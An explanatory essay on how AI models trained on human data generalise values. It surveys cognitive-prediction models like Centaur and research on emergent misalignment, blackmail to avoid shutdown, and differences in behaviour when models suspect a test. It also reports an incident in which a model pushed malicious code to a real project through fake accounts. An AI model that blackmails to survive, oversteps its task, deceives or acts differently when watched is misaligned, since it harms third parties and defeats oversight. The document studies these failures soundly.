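Reliability is harder to achieve for AI agents than for image classifiers. If an AI had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going rogue on each dangerous input, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a million such inputs. Carlsmith is hopeful about AI of intermediate ability, where one failure needn't be fatal because other copies could help contain it and develop safer methods. He still calls it "extremely scary" to depend on powerful AI with alien motives, and wants developers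 to find an alternative before they build a superintelligence.

The theft example shows why the move from safe to dangerous inputs may be especially hard. An AI that follows "don't get caught" acts like one that follows "don't steal" whenever somebody is likely to notice a theft, which is nearly always the case while developers are testing it. The two behave differently when the AI could get away with stealing, and that opportunity is part of what makes an input dangerous. An image classifier doesn't tend to fail just when nobody is checking. Carlsmith suggests that developers could keep training the AI after release on a random sample of its real work. If the AI couldn't tell which cases they would check, the dangerous inputs would look the same to it as those it was trained on.

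## Models trained on records of human choices and brain activity, 2024 to 2026

Chatbots learn about people mainly from what people write. Cognitive scientists have also trained networks on records of each choice people made in psychology experiments. These records cover a tiny part of human life, but they are probably the closest anyone has come to the imagined record. Researchers have tested the resulting models on people and tasks absent from the training data.

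### A language model trained on 160 experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, the best known of these models. The paper's data set, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices made by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. Each entry is a written transcript of one person's session. In one game, people see how leafy and how branchy a tree is and decide whether to plant it. The transcript includes the instructions, each tree, the key the person pressed and the points that followed.

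The researchers started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on ordinary text. They kept its 70 billion parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number. Training used the usual error for an imitation learner, which was calculated only on the human responses. One pass through the data took about five days on a single chip. Longer training led to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples more closely but does worse on new ones.

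Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in Psych-101 and tested it on the rest, then on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The scores below are the average error per choice, measured as in training, so lower is better. Psychologists designed the specialised models for particular kinds of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
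| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar game with flying carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A slot-machine game with three machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions from a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | None |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the person's choice a probability of about 0.64, compared with 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the specialised models. No model could score zero, because people are inconsistent. If someone takes the same gamble eight times in ten, even a perfect predictor scores 0.50 on that choice.

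The flying-carpet test changed only the story, but the other two tests differed more from the training data. Psych-101 had games with two slot machines and with more than three, but none with exactly three, and it had no logic problems. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment it had not trained on, including moral dilemmas.

In another test, people had tried to predict the moves of either human players or an artificial player. The human players were easier to predict, both for people and for Centaur, which had 64 per cent accuracy for human players and 35 per cent for the artificial player. The 64 per cent figure comes from this one game, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported it as Centaur's top accuracy across the experiments.

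Part of Centaur's lead over the specialised models comes from how the researchers compared them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. In the Centaur comparison, each specialised model had one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to a person by reading their earlier choices.

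### Whether Centaur uses the task

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in a person's earlier choices. For example, someone who has pressed J nine times out of ten will probably press J again, whatever the game. In the paper's tests, Centaur beat specialised models even without a description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than them when the researchers removed the person's earlier choices.

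Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran similar tests at Zhejiang University on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They tried three changes to the transcripts:

- They removed the instructions but kept everything that happened in the session. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- They removed everything except the list of keys the person pressed. Centaur beat the specialised models on two of the four.
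- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur went on predicting the choices people had made, and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

Live Science described the instruction as "Please choose option A", but Liu and Ding used different wording. They concluded that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial patterns.

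The order to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The rest of the transcript still showed a person pressing other keys, and Centaur was trained to predict people, not to obey orders. If someone has ignored an instruction twenty times, a good predictor should predict that they will ignore it again. Removing only the instructions also proves little, because a reader could still work out the game from the trees and the points.

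The result from the bare list of key presses is harder to dismiss, but people do repeat and alternate their choices, so a model of human behaviour should make some use of these habits. Centaur also predicted much better with the full transcript than with an altered one in almost every comparison. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that the tests cover too few tasks, only four, to refute the wider programme, but do enough to "shift the burden of proof".

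A larger test favours the view that such models use what happens in the task. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. For 27 experiments, they kept the layout of each transcript but replaced the details of what people saw and what they won with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had learned and left them predicting worse than chance. Changing the order of the rounds made a difference in tasks where earlier responses determined what came next, but not in tasks where the rounds were independent. A model that only copied habits would not show this pattern. Oh and Gobet didn't run these tests on Centaur, so it may rely more on habit than their models do.

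### Playing without a person to follow

In all of these tests, the model predicted one choice at a time and was then shown the person's actual choice. Namazova and colleagues instead had Centaur play by itself, so its own choices became part of the transcript.

The difference matters in a 100-round game with two slot machines, where one pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and the payout rates swap after 50 rounds. Suppose a person notices the swap and changes machine once. The rule "they will choose what they chose last time" then wrongly predicts only one of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that plays the game by repeating its own last choice stays with the same machine for all 100 rounds, despite the swap.

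Centaur behaved a little like this rule. It predicted the choices in this game better than Llama did, but when it played the game itself, it adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machine. The choices it predicted came from a simple learning formula rather than from people, so this part of the evidence is indirect.

Namazova and colleagues also used human data from a second game, in which people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted these people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but when it played the game itself, it did not explore more when it had more choices left. In a card-sorting test that was not in Psych-101, Centaur made far more errors than people do, both by sticking to a rule after it had changed and by abandoning a correct one.

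Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same exploration game and reached a more favourable conclusion. It earned an average of 54.12 points, close to the human average of 52.78, and seemed to explore about as much as people. The teams may have disagreed because they measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total points, which a player can match without changing strategy when a human would, and an overall measure of exploration. Namazova and colleagues compared how often Centaur and people chose the better machine as the rounds ran out.

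This criticism matters more for safety than the one about instructions. An imitator in use has to act on the consequences of its own choices, like the driving network that braked because its own brake light was on. Although Centaur is far larger than that network, its good predictions were still poor evidence of how it would act.

Centaur's own choices can still be useful in experiments close to its training data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used them to look for theories of how people weigh several features of a product, and found theories that also held for people. Participants in that task aren't told whether a choice was right, and each round is independent, so the weaknesses that Namazova and colleagues found could not arise. The paper recommends returning to human participants as experiments become less like those in Psych-101.

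### A memory for 256 digits

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested whether Centaur shares basic human limits. Cathleen O'Grady's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), a news article in *Science*, reports that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven. The team could also prompt the model to respond in one millisecond, which no person can do.

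The digit test is a small example of what David Krueger worried about in 2019, that a network would acquire a human ability without the human limit. Llama can look back at any earlier part of its text, so it would have to learn to forget from examples of people forgetting. Psych-101 includes memory experiments, but they evidently did not teach Centaur to forget in a list this long.

Bowers's team tested reaction times differently from Binz and colleagues, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur helps to predict how long people take, drawing on an old finding that people respond more slowly when they are less certain. They fitted a formula to nearly four million recorded times to convert Centaur's uncertainty about each choice into a response time. The formula accounted for 87 per cent of the variation, compared with 75 per cent when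 they used Llama's uncertainty. The human times set the formula's scale, but Centaur had no such scale when Bowers's team prompted it for a time directly.

Bowers also argues that Centaur gives human-like outputs by mechanisms unlike those of a mind, just as a digital clock can show the same time as an analogue clock but work quite differently inside. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, he and his colleagues add that even a model that passed every test of behaviour might explain nothing about how people think.

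This is a strong objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict human behavior. The 256-digit result counts against Centaur even as a predictor, because there its outputs differ from people's.

Other critics accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of thinking. Orr and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call it a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur reads the start of a story about somebody taking part in an experiment and predicts how the story continues, without ever taking part itself. On that account, Centaur is like the actress who studies the drinkers in a bar, and its success at moral dilemmas would show that it can predict people's values without showing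 that it has values of its own.

A critic told The New York Times (2025) that the goal of the field is understanding rather than prediction. Marcel Binz agreed that Centaur did not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but hoped it would serve as a benchmark for such theories.

### A rival with 452,608 parameters

Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, later combined a few long-established ideas about memory into CORE, a very different model of the same kind of data. CORE has 452,608 parameters, about one for every 150,000 in Centaur, and was trained only on transcripts of experiments.

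CORE is a stack of six memory layers. As a layer reads, its old contents fade a little, and it then stores whatever it failed to predict. For a single remembered quantity, the rule is

new memory = αm + β(x − αm)

where m is the old memory, x is the new input, α is the share of the old memory that survives, and β is the learning rate. If nothing fades (α = 1), β is 0.5, and the input is always 1, the memory goes from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. CORE works out α and β from the context, so it can learn quickly at the start of a game and clear its memory when a new one begins. Binz and Schulz found signs that it does both, as psychologists believe people do.

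Binz and Schulz trained CORE on 137 experiments from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101, and compared it with Centaur on 597,873 held-out choices. CORE scored about 0.44 per choice and Centaur about 0.65, where lower is better, and CORE did better in 47 of the 62 studies. The comparison may favor CORE, because it was trained on choices by other people in the same experiments, and Binz and Schulz don't report training Centaur on the new data.

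They also let CORE act on its own choices, a test on which Namazova and colleagues had found Centaur weak. CORE reproduced 50 of the 67 effects they checked from the original human experiments. It did best at exploration, with 11 out of 11, and worst at language and social judgement, with 7 out of 12. One of its failures concerned values directly. People's answers to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others depend on the wording of the question, but CORE's did not. Binz and Schulz suspect that tasks like this draw on people's knowledge from outside the laboratory.

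CORE and Centaur both predict human choices better than most models psychologists have designed by hand, but they work very differently. Their accuracy is therefore weak evidence that either one works as people do. Binz and Schulz say that CORE's principles are interpretable but its computations are not.

Oh and Gobet's results show more directly how a good match can hide differences. Eight of their models, from two families and with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, did almost equally well on new participants in experiments from the training data, typically giving people's choices a probability between 0.58 and 0.60. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the probabilities were lower and varied more between models, from 0.36 to 0.45. Larger models did better on these experiments, so the gap probably reflects differences in ability more than rival rules like those in the wallet example.

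More data of the same kind would not have helped much. Each time Oh and Gobet doubled the number of participants, their largest model's score rose by a smaller amount, from a gain of 0.016 at the first doubling to 0.008 at the fourth. The range of experiments limited the models, which supports the earlier point that a bigger record closes gaps only if it covers new kinds of situation.

### Predicting one particular person

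People differ in what they value, so a model of the average participant would miss much about any one of them. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate about 1,000 real people by giving a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person. The simulations predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

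Later work suggests that less detailed information does little to help models predict what individuals choose. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used Psych-201, which covers 208,021 participants. They inserted facts about the person before each transcript, such as age, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and answers to questionnaires. The average effect on the models' predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. This doesn't contradict Park's result, because a two-hour interview contains far more information than such a list, and survey answers differ from choices in a game.

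A person's earlier behaviour may be more informative than a description of them. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) trains a model on pairs of transcripts to predict what someone will do in one task from what they did in another. In four comparisons, giving the model the original transcripts instead of shuffled ones reduced its error by between 0.006 and 0.068, a mostly small gain.

In their 2026 study, Binz and colleagues also found that post-training makes language models worse at predicting people. In three families of models, versions trained to follow instructions, to reason or to interpret images nearly always predicted participants less well than the pretrained model they came from. The gap for instruction-following versions grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in the later Qwen3.5, although the pretrained models kept improving. One of the largest gaps was on reasoning tasks, where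 people make systematic mistakes and developers train models to give correct answers.

This is further evidence that today's assistants are not pure imitators, but not that they have worse values. For example, a model that has stopped making a common human error in logic is less like a person but more useful. Extra training doesn't always make a model less like people, since Centaur's extra training made it better than Llama at predicting people in new tasks.

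### Recording the brain as well as the choice

In 2018, Gwern Branwen reviewed proposals to train networks on recordings of brain activity as well as behaviour. Such a network would have to reproduce some of the brain activity that leads to a choice, so it should have fewer ways to reach the right answer by a method the brain doesn't use.

Suppose the brain turns a situation x into some internal state f(x), and then turns that state into a choice:

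choice = g(f(x))

A record of choices constrains only the two steps together, but recordings of the internal state constrain the first step separately, so they can rule out explanations that fit every choice. In the found wallet example, the recorded choices could not distinguish the owner rule from the exposure rule. If a scanner could detect worry about being seen, and people on busy streets returned wallets without showing that worry, this would be evidence against the exposure rule, even if nobody had ever found a wallet on an empty street. Similarly, in He and colleagues' artificial systems, recording one internal unit distinguished two systems that gave identical outputs.

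Brain recordings don't come with labels, so somebody still has to know which activity represents worry about being seen. The network could also match the recording with one part and make the choice with another, just as it could with reported feelings. Developers could prevent this by making the choice depend only on the states that match the recording, but then the recording would have to contain everything the choice depends on.

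Current recordings fall far short of that. The brain comparison in the Centaur study used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow over seconds. Binz and colleagues averaged activity within each of 100 regions of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and each region contains many millions of neurons.

The researchers tested whether training Centaur on human choices had made its internal states more like brain activity. Centaur had not been trained on the brain recordings. In the main test, 94 people each made 300 choices in a scanner. For each person and brain region, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of Centaur's internal numbers to predict activity, then tested it on a part of the session they had kept back. Centaur's internal states predicted the activity better than Llama's at every layer they compared.

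A second test mainly checked whether the extra training had damaged Centaur's match with brain activity, and it evidently had not. The test used scans of five people who had each read 1,000 short sentences, a task unrelated to Psych-101. The correlation between predicted and actual activity was on average only 0.007 higher for Centaur than for Llama. This difference was barely statistically significant when the researchers pooled all the layers (p = 0.045), and not significant at any single layer.

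Bowers's clock example shows why such results are hard to interpret. Someone who could read a digital clock's memory could predict the position of an analogue clock's hands almost perfectly, although the digital clock has no hands or gears. Accurate prediction shows that two systems contain the same information, but they may have arrived at it by different methods. The score also depends on how rich a model's internal states are. Binz and colleagues give this as the reason a conventional cognitive model predicted brain activity much less well than Centaur. Comparing Centaur with Llama is fairer because the two models are almost the same size.

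Oh and Gobet cite 2025 work which found that larger pretrained language models match human brain responses better than smaller ones do, and that models trained to follow instructions match them no better than pretrained models of the same size.

Knowing that a network and a human brain represent the same information is still somewhat useful, because a network can't rely on a fact it doesn't represent. In the experiments on video games and driving, networks went wrong when they relied on different facts from the intended ones. But a network may represent a fact without using it. Researchers can test whether a language model uses a fact by altering its internal states, as they did for addition. They can't alter human brains nearly as precisely, so for most decisions they still can't compare which facts models and people use.

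### How far laboratory choices reach

In the experiments behind Centaur and CORE, people mostly chose between slot machines, gambles and categories, usually for points or small sums. Psych-101 focuses on learning and decision-making, leaves out anything that researchers can't express in text, and draws heavily on people from rich Western countries. Federico Adolfi, a computational cognitive scientist, told *Science* that 160 experiments cover only a tiny part of cognition.

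Psych-201 is broader, but Binz and Schulz note that its experiments typically last less than an hour. They therefore don't show how people change over months, or which commitments people keep for years even when that requires sacrifice, and these are much of what we usually mean by someone's values. A person who picks the riskier slot machine in an experiment may still be cautious about everything that matters to them.

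Some researchers are collecting data closer to the imagined record. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on more than a million decisions, people's own writing, and their scores on psychological questionnaires covering 109 traits and attitudes. But the scores are self-reports, so Chiron learns from them to predict what people say about themselves, and people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

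Moral choices appear in these collections mainly as hypothetical dilemmas. Centaur predicted people's answers to some dilemmas it had not trained on, which is an encouraging but limited result. What people say they would do may differ from what they do when someone's life or their own career is at stake. Laboratories also cannot give participants the kind of power that Cohen and Hutter's argument depends on.

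## How values learned from human text hold up in new situations, 2025 and 2026

A model's answers to hypothetical dilemmas show whether it can predict what people value. Chatbots now also write programs, send emails and operate other software for people, so researchers can put a chatbot in an unfamiliar situation and see whether it acts on the values it can describe.

### What insecure code changed

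In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several finished chatbots (trained them a little further) on examples in which the assistant wrote a program with a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code and, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions, although the new examples had all been about code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised for programming. It didn't appear when the examples contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

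The training examples fitted at least two rules, "put flaws in programs" and "harm the person you are talking to". The narrow rule would have given no training error, but the models moved some way towards the broad one, as one would expect from the persona selection model. To generalise like this, a model must represent something that sabotaging a program and being cruel in conversation have in common. It probably learned that connection from human writing.

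The experiment is also evidence that training can easily change how a model uses such concepts. Developers had already trained these models to be helpful and harmless in a wide range of conversations, and further training on examples from a single topic undid part of that. A model that has a concept of malice may or may not act on it, and Carlsmith accepted the same about honesty.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the change to fine-tuning that erodes earlier safety training. On this account, older behaviour returns, and the examples don't teach the model malice. The educational examples count against a simple version of this explanation, because they also contained insecure code but didn't have this effect. Under both explanations, the model had already learned what harmful behaviour was before it was fine-tuned.

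### Teaching a model what to do and why

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several developers would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this and carry over to other situations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in three kinds of simulated scenario, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model took the harmful option 22 per cent of the time on average.

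The researchers first trained on about 10,000 examples of an assistant turning down very similar temptations, but this helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons worked far better. To produce these, they gave a model extra instructions about honesty and respect for human decisions while it wrote the answers, then deleted those instructions before training. The amounts of text below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

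| Extra training | Amount of text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusing similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusing them and giving ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last row is the most informative. In those examples, a person asked for advice about a difficult choice and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. The assistant faced no temptation of its own and had no tools, yet the model trained on them behaved better when it later faced a temptation itself. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

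A model could do well on the three scenarios and still misbehave elsewhere. Training on similar temptations reduced harmful choices in those scenarios but did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader audit that covered other situations. The model trained on advice did best in the audit. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on artificial temptations, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations unlike those it had trained on, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

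Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure came largely from a gap in the training examples. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of plain conversations without tools. As with the owner's loss and the risk of exposure in the wallet example, two features had always appeared together, so training did not determine whether the model should behave well when it could act as well as talk. When the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the conversations, the model improved faster on the three scenarios, even though the tools were never useful in those conversations.

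In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. This material was not about blackmail, but training on it cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, so they weren't only memorising it. But a model's answers still differed depending on whether it was asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The researchers take this to mean that the model had not fully identified with the character called Claude, in which case it knew a set of values without entirely adopting them.

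### How far stories about good AI carry

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a similar idea during pretraining, when a model first learns language, by adding text about well-behaved AI to the training data. The model made better choices, and adding the text only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. The benefit also survived post-training, much as Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second.

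OpenAI then tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini, with much heavier reward training. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes three versions of this model. One was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AI systems chose to behave well, another on as many documents in which they chose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then had the same reward training in mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

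The documents affected behaviour mainly in tests that resembled them. On multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems, the three versions scored in the expected order. In the original study, models chose the better action about 75 per cent of the time after good examples and 60 per cent after bad ones. OpenAI's scores were higher overall, and the gap was smaller.

The pattern mostly disappeared in conversation. The version that had read about good AI and the version that had read about bad AI scored about the same on five of seven tests. The first did better on a blackmail test, and the second did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both did at least as well as the version that had read neither set. The models' average scores did not differ significantly when they had to carry out tasks, in tests of secret rule-breaking and of cheating on impossible programming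 problems.

OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether or not the AI in the story misbehaves. If so, the model learned that such situations matter but not which choice to make. OpenAI adds that 340 million tokens may not have been enough, and that other kinds of document might work better.

This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's results, because the two companies tested different things. Anthropic used stories and documents about its constitution, then trained for harmless behaviour. OpenAI used one existing collection of fictional scenarios and deliberately left out safety training. The documents reduced blackmail in both studies. It is unclear which of the differences mattered, because no experiment varied them one at a time.

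Li, Wichers and colleagues come closest to the problem in the wallet table in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They hypothesise that examples of good behaviour don't specify how a model should generalise from them, especially when the lesson is a complex principle. So after pretraining, and before training the model on any examples, they train it on varied documents that discuss its written specification. Anthropic says these documents teach the model the "what and why" of the specification. Li and colleagues report that two models with identical fine-tuning can then generalise differently, depending on which documents they were trained on beforehand.

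Suppose one copy of a model is trained on documents saying that a good assistant returns wallets because the owner's loss matters, while another is trained on documents saying that it returns them to protect its developer's reputation. Both copies then train on the same examples of wallets returned on busy streets. They might well act differently on an empty street. The examples fit both motives, so the documents would have supplied the inductive bias toward one of them. Developers could therefore influence which motive a model learns by choosing the documents.

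### Predicting how one value affects another

Training a model on one good value can damage another. Researchers reported in 2026 that models trained to be warmer and more empathetic told users what they wanted to hear and made substantially more errors, which a developer would not expect from the definition of warmth.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to forecast such effects before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained copies of four open models, two sizes each of Olmo and Qwen, on one value at a time. They then tested the copies in 11,188 situations where two values recommended different actions. If the original model acted on some value in a share *a* of the relevant situations, and the trained copy did so in a larger share *a′*, the effect was

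G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)

If the share fell, they divided the change by *a* instead. Suppose a model acts honestly in 60 per cent of these conflicts. If training on kindness raises the share to 70 per cent, G is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, because the training has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. If it lowers the share to 45 per cent, G is −0.15/0.60 = −0.25.

Comparing written descriptions of the values barely predicted these effects. This method assumes that training on a value will promote others with similar descriptions, and its predicted rankings had a correlation of 0.05 with the actual ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues did much better by comparing activity inside the model. For each value, they recorded the difference in activity between answers that supported it and answers that opposed it, then checked which values produced similar differences. The best of these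 methods reached a correlation of 0.45. No similarity measure could have scored above 0.89, because training on honesty can affect kindness more than training on kindness affects honesty, and a similarity measure gives the pair the same score in both directions.

If both rankings came from normally distributed data, a correlation of 0.45 would correctly predict which of two randomly chosen effects is larger about 65 per cent of the time. A correlation of 0.05 would do so about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

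The pattern of similarities between values was much the same in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.84. As with Schiffman's language models, agreement between models doesn't show that people have the same pattern.

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a message into the conversation that made the model appear to have already acted against its values, and looked at how it continued. Models held to their values better when the values in the set had more similar internal representations, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the descriptions of the values made no reliable difference.

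The internal activity contained information about later behaviour that the descriptions of the values lacked, so examining it might help to predict which of two models that behaved equally well in training will behave better elsewhere. Liu and colleagues used it to predict the effects of training on a value, but nobody has yet tested their method on such a pair of models. With a correlation of 0.45, it would probably pick the wrong one often.

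### An attack on a real software project

The experiments described so far all used invented situations, but in July 2026 a model acted against real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left the model's internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

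UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that, in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

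While doing this, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as characters in the exercise, so it may have honestly mistaken real people for part of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation for AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. They stopped the original run just before the model submitted its code and replaced what had happened so far with a summary, as developers routinely do in long tasks. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They let the model continue from each version of the summary, and separately asked it about the situation.

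With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But when it continued the task, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Prohibiting the attacks stopped most of them, but evidence that a real person would suffer didn't stop any. The model's conduct may have depended on what its instructions allowed and hardly at all on the harm. In terms of the wallet example, it could state the owner rule when asked but didn't follow it when it acted. People also fail to do what they say is right, but very few security testers would say that an attack would injure a stranger and then carry it out every time. The model therefore imitated people poorly as well as behaving badly.

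Five of the six other models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends somewhat on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were the only models that still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

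Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. It sometimes cited the date, because it took 2026 to be a fictional future. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on. Mythos 5 wasn't simply worse at reasoning, since some less capable models made fewer of these errors. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task. Much of their evidence is what the models wrote while reasoning, which may be no more accurate than Claude's account of adding by carrying the 1.

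### Why newer models attacked less

The institute also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking challenges to measure how often they would attack someone uninvolved in the task. The table shows the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver malicious code to such a person, and the main reason found in the models' reasoning when they held back.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
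|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never attempted delivery. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly found it too difficult. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 would therefore be the greater worry. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly conclude that Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 might attack more often where attacking is easier.

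Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. A model that behaves well when it recognises a test might behave differently when it doesn't. Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and never attacks in those, but attacks in 10 per cent of the situations it takes to be real. Testers would measure an attack rate of 1 per cent, while the rate in ordinary use would be 10 per cent. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of tests explains it.

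The test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that has correctly worked out that its target is simulated may attack in the belief that nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra described its tool responses as fabricated in 89 per cent of runs, which makes its 32 per cent result hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still treat such attacks as important evidence, because in the real incident the model was just as ready to call real people simulated.

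Newer models haven't made values easier to test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic used tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, the model's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Such an estimate would be more useful, because a model that behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test would be no less trustworthy for noticing one.

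### Human text or reward training

When a model trained on human writing misbehaves, it may be imitating something in that writing, or it may have learned that misbehaving helps it succeed at tasks. Developers need better training documents to fix the first problem and better rewards to fix the second.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour mainly to the human text it was trained on, together with gaps in its safety training. They think the model treated the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might. When they replaced the name Claude with other names in one of the scenarios, the model behaved considerably worse, as though its safety training were tied to the character called Claude. Training on stories about better-behaved AI systems reduced the misbehaviour without any change to later training. These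 results are good reasons to think that human text contributed to the misbehaviour.

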